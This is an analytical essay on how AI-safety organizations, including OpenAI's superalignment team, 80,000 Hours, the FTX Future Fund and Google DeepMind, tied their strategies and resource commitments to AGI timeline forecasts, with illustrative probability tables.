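In another footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had been solved. If the team did not have very high confidence in its solutions, OpenAI hoped the findings would still help everyone plan.

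### How the team chose four years

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave two long interviews within weeks of the announcement. In Filan's AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the team had wanted a very ambitious goal that it felt it could achieve, and whose results would still be usable if AI improved very fast. He added later that four years was a period the team could realistically plan for and was short enough to create urgency.

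Only one of these considerations, being useful if AI progresses quickly, clearly depends on a forecast. The others are about what a research team can do and what motivates it. A team that expected superintelligence in 2060 might also set a four-year goal, because people work harder towards a date they can imagine.

Wiblin asked about the forecast more directly in the second interview, for 80,000 Hours, when he read out a listener's question about whether Leike expected AGI in roughly four years. Leike didn't give a date. He said nobody knew how the future would go, but many of his colleagues thought AI systems could become much more capable within a few years. He wanted to solve the problem before anyone needed the solution, ideally far in advance. He described the four years as "kind of a middle ground" between not knowing how much time there was and wanting an ambitious deadline that the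 team could still meet.

A deadline can depend on a forecast without being the forecast date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can choose between a plan with a 40% chance of solving alignment in four years and a more thorough plan with a 50% chance of solving it in eight. The solution is useful only if superintelligence hasn't arrived first. Using the same kind of exponential forecast as in the earlier examples, the plans compare as follows:

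| Median years to superintelligence | Four-year plan succeeds in time | Eight-year plan succeeds in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 29% |
| 20 | 35% | 38% |

The four-year plan is better if a team's median estimate of the time until superintelligence is below about 12 years. A team with a median of ten years would choose the plan even while believing that superintelligence had only a 24% chance of arriving within the four years. So the mid-2027 deadline doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI expected superintelligence in 2027.

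Leike worked back from that deadline when Filan asked where the team should be after two years. By mid-2026, it should have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher, if AI models were capable enough by then. By mid-2025, it should have a good idea of which techniques it would use to align that system, with mostly engineering left to do. The team therefore had about two years for the open research questions and about one final year in which automated researchers would work on superintelligence itself.

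The plan left only one year for the hardest part of the problem, but Leike expected research to be much faster by then. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If AI did 99% of the work and human time were the only bottleneck, the team could do about a century of research at its old pace in that final year. He also thought it "reasonably likely" that AI would at some point improve very quickly, perhaps from week to week, and said that human researchers would have no chance of keeping up without AI's help.

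Leike told Filan how the plan would change if the forecast was wrong, which organizations seldom do when they announce a strategy. If progress slowed a lot, there might be no model good enough to do useful alignment research. His team had tried GPT-4 for this and found it wasn't smart enough. A slowdown would make the project take longer, but it would also make the problem less urgent. If progress sped up and superintelligence looked likely to arrive in less than four years, the team would have to adapt its plan. Leike named no threshold for either case, so this falls well short of a commitment that outsiders could check. But he did say that the deadline depended on the pace of AI progress before anyone knew what that pace would be.

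His answer also shows that the plan as a whole depended less on timelines than the deadline did, because it fits the favorable case from the earlier model, in which better AI shortens both the timeline and the research time.

The forecast therefore contributed to the deadline. Many people at OpenAI thought they might not have ten years, so a ten-year program looked too slow. The forecast didn't explain the choice of four years rather than three or five, for which Leike cited ambition, feasibility and urgency. The goal also helped with recruitment. The announcement was partly a job advertisement for machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and Leike ended the AXRP interview by inviting people to apply if solving the problem in four years appealed to them.

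### What else had changed by 2023

Leike had also started to think alignment would be easier. He told Filan there was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, and that a year earlier he would have said about 60%. Whether the team would succeed within four years was a separate question, and a play-money prediction market put that chance at 15% at the time. Leike published no similar before-and-after figures for his timelines.

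Leike's reasons came mostly from language models. Training on so much human writing had already taught them a good deal about what people want, so the remaining problem was to make them act on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had also worked better than he expected. In early tests on tasks from paying customers, people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model a hundred times larger without this training. Leike didn't think RLHF would work on superintelligence, because people can't rate work they don't understand. But it was the first alignment method his field had seriously tried, and if it had failed, he would have concluded that the problem was harder than he thought.

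The success of language models is also an obvious reason to expect AGI sooner, so it could have both shortened the forecast and made the plan look feasible. An alignment team might have despaired, as MIRI's leaders did, if it saw only the shorter forecast, and could have taken its time if it saw only that the plan looked feasible. Leike's stated reasons for a four-year effort draw on both effects.

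The superalignment team was also less new than the announcement suggested. Leike explained that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two parts, one working on the company's current models and the other on problems that didn't exist yet. When ChatGPT became a major product, the work on current models grew into a project for probably more than a hundred people on other teams. The remaining part was basically the superalignment team. Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team started with about 20 people, and he expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred.

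OpenAI would have had some team working on these problems in late 2023 whatever its forecast. The announcement added a public deadline, a chief scientist who made alignment his main research focus, and a promise of compute, which was by far the most expensive of the three.

### What OpenAI promised

The team wanted so much compute because it planned to turn compute into alignment research. It intended to use AI models to help people evaluate other models' work, run automated tools that examine every part of a large neural network, and eventually run many copies of an automated researcher. Leike told Wiblin that no existing method was ready to use at that scale yet.

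Leike said nobody could estimate how much compute the work would need. He told Filan that the 20% figure had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. If it had been much larger, people could have doubted that the company would commit that much, since OpenAI also wanted to train state-of-the-art models. The forecast therefore had even less influence on the size of the budget than on the deadline. The budget was a compromise between alignment research and the company's main business, and depended on how much compute that business could spare.

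Leike took the promise as evidence of the company's sincerity. On Twitter he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then. "Nobody forced them to," he told Wiblin. Handing over the computing power at once would have been strong evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI only promised to provide it over four years. That promise required little of the company in July 2023 and immediately helped it recruit researchers and look responsible.

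OpenAI's promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" was also loosely worded. Leike explained that "secured to date" covered everything the company had access to or had ordered, but nothing it might buy later. One of Wiblin's listeners was suspicious because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as a company grows. Leike replied that people should compare the amount with other spending on alignment rather than spending on making AI more capable. He said that it was more than three times OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and that he was confident of getting more compute if the team had a good plan for using it.

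A source in Kahn's May 2024 Fortune article said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table shows how much these interpretations differ for a hypothetical company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its compute each year.

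| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units every year | 20% of all compute | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The team would get four times as much compute in total under the first reading as under either of the others. Under the last one, the company could give the team 1% of its compute for a year and claim to be keeping its promise.

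### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to providing the 20%. The team received a much smaller share through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about these refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

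In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned on May 17, 2024, and wrote on X that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is milder than that of the anonymous sources, since he described the compute shortage as occasional and didn't mention the 20%. But he gave it under his own name when, as Kahn reports, departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity for criticizing OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never enforced this provision and was removing it.

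In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, it reported that the team got around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This supports Kahn's account and makes it more precise, although the two reports may not be fully independent, because both publications could have spoken to some of the same people.

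A share of 1–2% in the first year doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the team would have received that much under the most gradual reading of it. That reading fits the research plan, since the team would need far more compute once it had automated researchers to run. Leike also told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team, so other teams' work might count towards the total.

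The refusals are harder to excuse, because if OpenAI had been saving most of the compute for 2026 and 2027, it could have told the team so, and it had little reason to refuse modest requests from a group so far below its eventual share. The company also called the team its "chief basic research bet" on this problem, so another team is unlikely to have been receiving the missing compute for the same purpose. OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year into the four years, more than a year before the first milestone Leike had described.

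OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization instead of keeping them apart, Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, an article for The Information. This approach has some merit. Leike had told Filan that he was at OpenAI partly because he could work closely with its other teams, and the company had already spread its work on current models across many of them. But the superalignment team existed to study problems that AI systems didn't have yet, and such work is easy to postpone on a team with a product to finish. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

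### When the trouble began

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the staff revolted until he returned. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never came back to work. The sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's compute. One source disputed this account and said the shortage had affected the team from the beginning.

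If the five are right, the team lost an internal conflict that had nothing to do with AI timelines, and OpenAI might have kept its promise under other circumstances. If the sixth is right, OpenAI's leadership probably never gave the promise much weight. Both could be partly true, since a shortage in the summer could have worsened in the winter. In both accounts, OpenAI withheld the compute for reasons other than coming to expect superintelligence later.

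Rosie Campbell testified about OpenAI's priorities in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She had joined in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, which OpenAI also disbanded in 2024. According to NeuronFeed, she said that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, and that OpenAI gradually became "more like a product-focused organization". Her testimony agrees with Leike's remark about products, and it describes a gradual shift more than a sudden change in November 2023. But it concerns the company's general direction, not how it divided its compute.

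Musk's central claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity". Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way for OpenAI to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The verdict does not establish that OpenAI gave its superalignment team what it had promised.

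### Whose reason it was

Leike and Sutskever are credited with writing the announcement, with contributions from others on their team. They wrote "we believe it could arrive this decade" on the company's behalf. They certainly believed it themselves, but others at the company may not have. Executives other than Leike and Sutskever later decided on the team's compute.

The evidence that Leike and Sutskever acted on their forecast is fairly good. Sutskever made the problem his main research focus while he was chief scientist of the world's most prominent AI company. Leike gave interviewers detailed milestones and explained how they depended on the speed of AI progress. He left when he found the work increasingly hard to do, which would be surprising if he had used the forecast only to win a budget.

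The evidence about the executives allows several explanations. They may have thought superintelligence was further away, or they may have shared the forecast but preferred a different kind of safety work. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a "very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn understood them to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon could reasonably think testing the next model is more urgent than preparing for the one after it.

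Or they may have put products first, as Leike and Campbell suggested. Altman's comments to the New Yorker make it more likely that his priorities differed from the team's. Tech Brew reports that he said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The short timeline that led Leike to ask for compute could also have given the people above him a reason to refuse it. An AI company that expects superintelligence within the decade may want to build it before its competitors do, and would then be reluctant to spare a fifth of its chips for other work. MIRI never faced this problem, because it had no AI models to train and its forecast gave it no reason to compete with its own researchers for compute.

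OpenAI therefore fails the test of whether resources followed the announcement, but this is weak evidence about whether the team's reasons were sincere, because the people who believed in the plan didn't control the budget. Leike had anticipated a version of this conflict. He described to Filan a future in which a company has an AI system that is probably safe, could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing it, and has to keep telling its worried alignment experts that it can't wait much longer. Within a year, his own team faced a conflict between products and safety research over access to chips.

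### July 2027 and March 2028

The four years end in July 2027, but the superalignment team no longer exists. Leike had told Filan that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI described a different target, which was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that, by its own measurements, it had already built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities.

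Leike had made a similar distinction between running experiments, which he expected the AI industry to automate without his team's help, and the rest of alignment research, which it was the team's job to automate. The rest included deciding which experiments were worth running and what to do when experts disagreed about the most promising direction. OpenAI describes the system of September 2026 as mainly running experiments.

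The new date also suggests that the original schedule was too optimistic about AI models. Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, about 20 months before OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If the two systems need similar abilities, the superalignment team would probably have missed its deadline even with all of its compute, for what Leike called "the best reasons". The comparison is rough because the system Leike wanted might be possible earlier. It would never have to compete with other companies' products, so he was willing to accept one that was less capable than it could have been, as long as he could trust it.

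In 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for making AI safe, whereas its 2028 target is for making AI capable of research. Leike planned for the team to know how to align the automated researcher about a year before the system was mostly finished. If OpenAI meets its new target, it will need to know how to align the system by March 2028, when the system could start speeding up the development of its successors.

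Filan raised this danger in 2023 by asking whether automated researchers would also accelerate AI development. Leike thought they would, but that alignment would gain more if both fields benefited equally, because it had far fewer people to begin with. Whether they would benefit equally depends on how a company divides its chips between them, since chips limit how many automated researchers can work on a problem. If alignment received 20% of the compute for automated research, there would be four automated researchers making AI more capable for each one working on alignment, and if it received 2%, there would be 49.

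## What organizations did when timelines lengthened

After MIRI turned to policy, its forecasts only got shorter, and OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team before the team had to respond to a change in the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours is a better example of how an organization responds when its forecast lengthens. It narrowed its work to AGI in March 2025, giving its forecast as a reason, and publicly lengthened that forecast in 2026.

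### Why 80,000 Hours narrowed its work

The first reason 80,000 Hours gave was that AGI by 2030 was plausible. Five years earlier, most of its staff would have predicted a much later date. Bowerman, its chief executive, cited Metaculus forecasts, the research group Epoch's analysis of the limits to AI scaling, and the views of people inside AI companies. He also cited a report on short timelines by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who was about to join the staff.

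One reader objected that an AI system could meet most of the Metaculus question's conditions and still be unable to replace an office worker. It would have to pass tests of coding and general knowledge and assemble a complicated model car, none of which takes days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI, and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. His colleague Cody Fenwick said the Metaculus forecast was around 2056–2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later.

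80,000 Hours had other reasons too. Few people were working on the risks, and there was a "window of opportunity" to influence AGI before laws and norms were set. The organization didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. Fenwick added that the website didn't reflect how urgent the staff thought the problem was, and that they wanted to be honest with readers about it. Most of these reasons are stronger if AGI is fairly near, though none includes a date. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 would have less reason to worry that the window was closing.

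80,000 Hours also appears to have changed its beliefs about timelines before it changed its strategy. Chana Messinger, a new staff member, wrote in the discussion that the organization had been talking about the issue for more than a year. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours thanked people in the effective altruism community for pushing it to check whether its plans matched its beliefs about timelines.

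It is less clear whether 80,000 Hours was already moving in this direction. It already ranked AI risk first, and many of its staff saw AI risk as their main priority. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, described the change as something of a continuation of an earlier trend. But a reader who works on AI full-time pointed out that 80,000 Hours had recently given more prominence to factory farming and war between great powers, which an organization drifting steadily towards AI would be unlikely to do.

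### What changed in its programs

In 2024, about 12 of the 80,000 Hours podcast's 38 main episodes focused on AI. The organization tentatively planned to raise that share to around 80% over the next two years. It also expected to publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

Other programs at 80,000 Hours had less to change. The career advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. The job board kept listing jobs outside AI, since listing them takes little time away from AI work, but its staff raised the bar for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate and planned to spend less time looking for them. They still counted biosecurity and nuclear security as relevant to a world with short timelines. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book, because the text was nearly finished and it had a contract.

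The podcast kept to its planned new direction. Its stated aim in a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, reproduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), was to help the world "safely navigate the transition to transformative AI".

### A later forecast and the same strategy

After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" on its website but kept the strategy and nearly all of the argument for it. It also left its list of priorities for 2025 in place, so the edit by itself doesn't show that anyone had reconsidered the strategy.

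The forecast may have changed very little. 80,000 Hours published no percentages in either version, and a forecast for a fixed period changes as time passes, even if nobody changes their mind about the pace of progress. This would happen, for example, to a forecaster who always gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in the next year if it hasn't arrived yet.

| Period | Probability in March 2025 | Probability in March 2026 |
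| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 33% | 27% |
| 2030 to the end of 2035 | 26% | 29% |
| Within the next ten years | 57% | 57% |

In March 2026, this forecaster could truthfully give the same explanation as 80,000 Hours, that the later period is now more likely than the earlier one and neither is more than 50% likely, even though the only new evidence is that a year has passed without AGI. 80,000 Hours probably did change its mind somewhat, since many other forecasters did in 2025, but its wording doesn't show how much.

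The strategy may have stayed the same because the date never mattered much. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years before it narrowed its work. Its shortage of writers would be as much of a problem if AGI came in 2034 as in 2029. It could also change the date without rewriting the argument, which would have been difficult if the argument had depended on 2030.

It is also possible that the forecast mattered but was still short enough to support the same decision. 80,000 Hours kept its remark that five years ago most of its staff would have predicted a much later date, and applied it to the new wording. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, similarly says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that even 2036 would leave an incredibly short time to prepare for such a large shock.

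Before 2025, 80,000 Hours gave AI the same rank, but its staff's forecasts were longer, and it still gave most of its podcast to other subjects as late as 2024. This is some evidence that the forecast mattered, since the organization could have narrowed its work in 2017 or 2020 if the ranking had been enough. The comparison isn't clean, because ChatGPT had also made more people interested in AI. Koehler also hoped the new focus would attract new readers, such as older people and those who respond to urgency. Still, the forecast was probably a contributing cause. It mattered that AGI might arrive within about a decade, not specifically by 2030.

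A small delay in the expected arrival of AGI could even make career advice about AI more valuable. Suppose readers need three years to change careers. If the wait for AGI is exponentially distributed with a median of five years, there is a 66% chance that they finish before it arrives. With a median of eight years, the chance is 77%. Under the longer forecast, the problem is less urgent but more people have time to help with it, so it isn't obvious that 80,000 Hours should have moved back towards its old strategy.

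### Why a quick return was unlikely

80,000 Hours had said in its announcement that AGI was now its default direction and that it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. A high threshold makes sense for an organization that has to retrain staff and rebuild an audience each time it changes course. It also means that outsiders can infer little about why the organization adopted a strategy from the fact that it kept it.

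An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose broad career advice is worth 100 units a year, and advice about AI is worth 1,500 units a year divided by the median number of years until AGI. The two are equally valuable at a median of 15 years. If an organization plans five years ahead and loses one year's work whenever it changes strategy, it should move from broad advice to AI only when its median falls below 12 years, and move back only when it rises above 18.75. At a median of 15 years, it should keep its current strategy.

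A change of strategy can become harder to reverse with time. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours invited others to start projects in the areas it was leaving, and mentioned two existing advice services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. An organizer of a student group at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. If other services take over this work and its audience, 80,000 Hours will have less reason to return to it, even if it comes to expect much longer timelines.

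Forecasts also shortened again before an organization that decides slowly could have acted on the longer ones. According to Wiblin, people were pessimistic about AI progress in October 2025 because AI agents were unreliable and reasoning models hadn't generalized as well as many had hoped. In December, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave substantial projects to Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin was then finishing a video about why timelines had lengthened, and he now thinks it may be the worst-timed thing he has published. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts also lengthened and then shortened, and they published an update with Brendan Halstead in April 2026.

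Wiblin's own expectations about fully automated AI research and development moved by about a year between January and July 2026:

| His reaction if it happened | Year given in January | Year given in July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shocked | 2027 | 2026 |
| Could imagine it | 2028 | 2027 |
| Would find it plausible | 2029–2030 | 2028 |

He gave five reasons for the change, including that useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected them and that AI companies' revenue had grown unexpectedly fast. His one reason to expect AGI later was that AI was still bad at messy real-world tasks, such as running a shop. He thought a shift of about a year was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely, and he still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s.

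80,000 Hours had discussed its 2025 change for over a year, while the period of longer forecasts lasted less than that. An organization that took its forecast very seriously could have started to reconsider its strategy in the autumn and found by the spring that most of the reason to do so was gone. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether an organization's strategy depended on its forecast.

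Wiblin's view on slowing AI development did change while forecasts were getting shorter. In 2023, he was ambivalent and decided not to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause. By July 2026, he thought the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the drawbacks. He connected this to his shorter timelines, but he also mentioned that many people inside AI companies were frightened and wanted more time. This is his personal view, and changing it was far easier for him than changing strategy would be for 80,000 Hours.

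### What readers asked for

Many readers accepted that AI was urgent but thought 80,000 Hours was the wrong organization to specialize in it. In the most popular critical comment, a reader called Rockwell proposed that a separate organization handle AGI careers while 80,000 Hours kept at least a small version of its broader service, because newer groups couldn't quickly match its reputation or prominence in search results. Rockwell also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast.

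Fenwick replied that much of this work fit the new strategy, since staff would judge projects by how much they helped AI go better, not by how closely they related to AI. 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but a new brand would not settle what to do with its existing staff and website. Koehler added that the change was urgent and that building another organization would take a lot of time. Short timelines were therefore a reason both for making the change and for how 80,000 Hours carried it out.

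Others objected to the forecast itself. One commenter pointed to a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants thought wildly transformative outcomes were unlikely in the near future. The commenter hoped 80,000 Hours would reverse the change after a year or two. Fenwick answered that a lot had happened since 2022. He agreed there was a general reason to be skeptical of short timelines, but thought anyone relying on it would miss big changes like this one.

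A reader called Håkon asked what would happen to the organization's credibility if AI progress leveled off. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer. She wrote that this would probably be bad for the organization's impact but good for the world, and that she thought she would still feel good about having expressed the staff's uncertain views. Her reply is a reason to believe that the staff were sincere, because someone writing a purely strategic announcement would do better not to mention the risk to the organization's reputation.

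A reader suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if short timelines proved wrong. The reader proposed conditions such as AI investment falling below some number of billions of dollars a year, or AI models failing to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. This commitment would have made the strategy much easier to test and reassured people working on other problems that the narrower focus could end.

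80,000 Hours had already said that it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. It mentioned new information about how AI was likely to develop or about its own ability to have an impact, but the announcement contained no numbers or dates. Fenwick repeated that the staff would check whether events matched their expectations. An outsider can't use these statements to decide whether a particular forecast should have changed the strategy.

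The proposed commitment would probably not have sent 80,000 Hours back to its old work in 2026 either. Wiblin puts that year's capital spending on AI at perhaps $600 billion, and the benchmark condition could not be met before 2030. A commitment like this helps if AI progress stalls, but not if the median forecast moves by a few years. It can also go wrong if the benchmark is a bad measure of AGI, as the dispute about the Metaculus question shows, because AI models might pass the test while AGI remained decades away.

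Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler replied that people and organizations have always needed an intermediate goal. That is a fair defense of choosing a goal, but the critic worried that an organization might stop checking whether it had chosen the right one. The staff kept discussing forecasts after the change. In an interview summarized by Qureshi, co-founder Benjamin Todd sketches three timelines and discusses how automated AI research could affect people's career decisions.

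### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a large philanthropic funder of work on AI risk financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came closer to saying in advance which forecasts would change its strategy. Announcing the fund's AI Worldview Prize, Nick Beckstead wrote that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgments that other people hadn't examined closely enough. He wrote that the fund wanted to know quickly if it was wrong, because that would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

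Beckstead published three probabilities, along with thresholds at which a change would significantly alter the fund's thinking:

| Claim | Probability in 2022 | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Human extinction or a drastic loss of future potential from losing control of AGI, if it is developed by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

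An essay that moved one of these probabilities to a threshold would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the 2043 forecast, or the probability of catastrophe, below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a similar degree.

The fund set the thresholds far apart because it thought large changes would have clearer consequences for its work. Under an exponential forecast, a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 means a median wait of about 63 years. The upper threshold means about 24 years and the lower one about 133, so a revision from 63 years to 40 would not have reached either. By this standard, a change like the one in the earlier table, from 33% to 27% in a year, would be no reason to rethink a strategy.

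In the announcement, the fund promised prizes for changing its mind but did not commit to changing its grants. It only predicted that its spending would follow, and it did not say which programs would lose money if AGI looked less likely. In a footnote, Beckstead added that the probabilities were his own and might not represent those of his team or the fund's donors. The people who controlled the money might therefore never have shared his 20% estimate, and lowering it to 10% might not have affected their decisions.

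The fund also gave itself the final decision on whether Beckstead's mind had changed. A funder that has spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk has a motive not to find a skeptical essay convincing, so the fund planned to have superforecasters independently review some of the entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would receive at least $200,000. The superforecasters would have had no say over the fund's grants.

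FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest's December 23 deadline, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that it was now very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. The fund could make no more grants, so there is no way to know whether it would have changed its grantmaking.

The fund might have faced the question soon. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and by March 2025 the Metaculus forecast for AGI that Fenwick cited was 2030. Anyone whose median was 2030 would put the chance of AGI by 2043 above 50%, which exceeds the fund's upper threshold, although Metaculus's definition of AGI was easier to meet than the fund's. Beckstead had written in 2022 that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but that no argument for such short timelines had moved him far from his existing estimates.

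LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, a collection of posts related to the contest, includes one arguing that strong general AI is coming soon and another putting the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. An eligible entry that persuaded the fund of the lower figure would have won $1.5 million and, if Beckstead was right about the consequences, led the fund to spend its money quite differently.

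Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest, with the same AGI dates of 2043 and 2070. It offered a total of $225,000 for six essays that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk, and chose the winners after the contest closed on May 31, 2023. Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy was still making grants afterwards. But the prizes show only that the judges valued the arguments, so an outsider would have to compare grants from before and after the contest to see whether the essays affected its spending.

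## Comparison: organizations with similar timelines and different strategies

In 2023, organizations and people with similarly short timelines chose different work, so a short timeline was not enough to determine a strategy. MIRI, whose researchers had a median forecast of nine years, turned to policy. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and set up its superalignment team. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, also thought that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He took leave from grantmaking to work on safety standards that AI companies might adopt.

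The three forecasts were only roughly alike. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that arrival within the decade was probably less than 50% likely, but "too likely for my comfort". OpenAI gave no probability. Still, these differences seem too small to explain why the responses were as different as a political campaign, a research team and a standards project.

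### A grantmaker who left and a foundation that stayed

Karnofsky's other reason, unrelated to AI, was that he had always wanted to help build several organizations instead of running one indefinitely. Since 2018, he had been discussing with his colleague Alexander Berger and the foundation's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, how Open Philanthropy could run without him. They had prepared this particular step for more than a year, so the plan was older than ChatGPT. When a reader asked whether his timelines had shortened, Karnofsky replied that the move was partly about timelines, partly about the opportunities he saw and partly about Open Philanthropy's stage of development.

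Karnofsky would probably have handed over the foundation anyway. The forecast helps more to explain why he then turned to AI and kept working on it. In July 2023 he became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and worked only on AI. In April 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to continue the same work, as Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky Is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* reports. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

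One commenter was surprised by the leave because they had expected Karnofsky to do more for AI safety as the head of a large funder. Another replied that coordinating companies was also a form of leadership, and that he would probably be good at it. They disagreed about where he would be most useful, so they could still have held the same forecast.

Open Philanthropy kept its overall strategy. Moskovitz wrote in the same discussion that his timelines had shortened over about five years. He thought the foundation was spending too little on existential risks, partly because of this change and partly because the FTX Future Fund had collapsed, and he expected that spending to rise. But the foundation kept its global health program and remained a grantmaker. A funder that already supports work on AI risk can respond to a shorter timeline by increasing that funding, without announcing a new strategy.

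### Google DeepMind's two responses

In the spring of 2025, 80,000 Hours and Google DeepMind described their timelines in almost the same words within weeks of each other. 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible and narrowed its work. DeepMind called "powerful AI systems" by 2030 plausible, defining them as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It published a description of its approach to safety.

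*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reads more like an account of work under way than a change of direction. DeepMind was already carrying out its plan against misuse through a framework that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) writes that DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's own within months of September 2023. DeepMind also had less to give up than 80,000 Hours, which could stop writing about other problems. A safety group at an AI company already works on AI, so a short timeline can only affect which safety work it does.

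The forecast influenced the scope of DeepMind's paper, which left out foundational research and concentrated on measures that developers could add to existing training methods. DeepMind also postponed work on the risks specific to superintelligence, whereas OpenAI had treated the same uncertainty about the speed of progress as a reason to prepare for them.

DeepMind's assumption of "approximate continuity" helps explain the difference. It means that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation of AI before they face the next, and aligned systems could help align their successors. The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress could be in calendar time. Someone who expected a sudden jump to superintelligence would find DeepMind's plan inadequate even if they agreed with DeepMind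 about 2030.

DeepMind also considered what would happen if its assumptions failed. If progress with current methods stalled, much of its research would become less relevant, but the danger would also decrease. If developers switched to new methods, DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. The plan therefore depends more on the methods developers use to build AGI than on when they build it.

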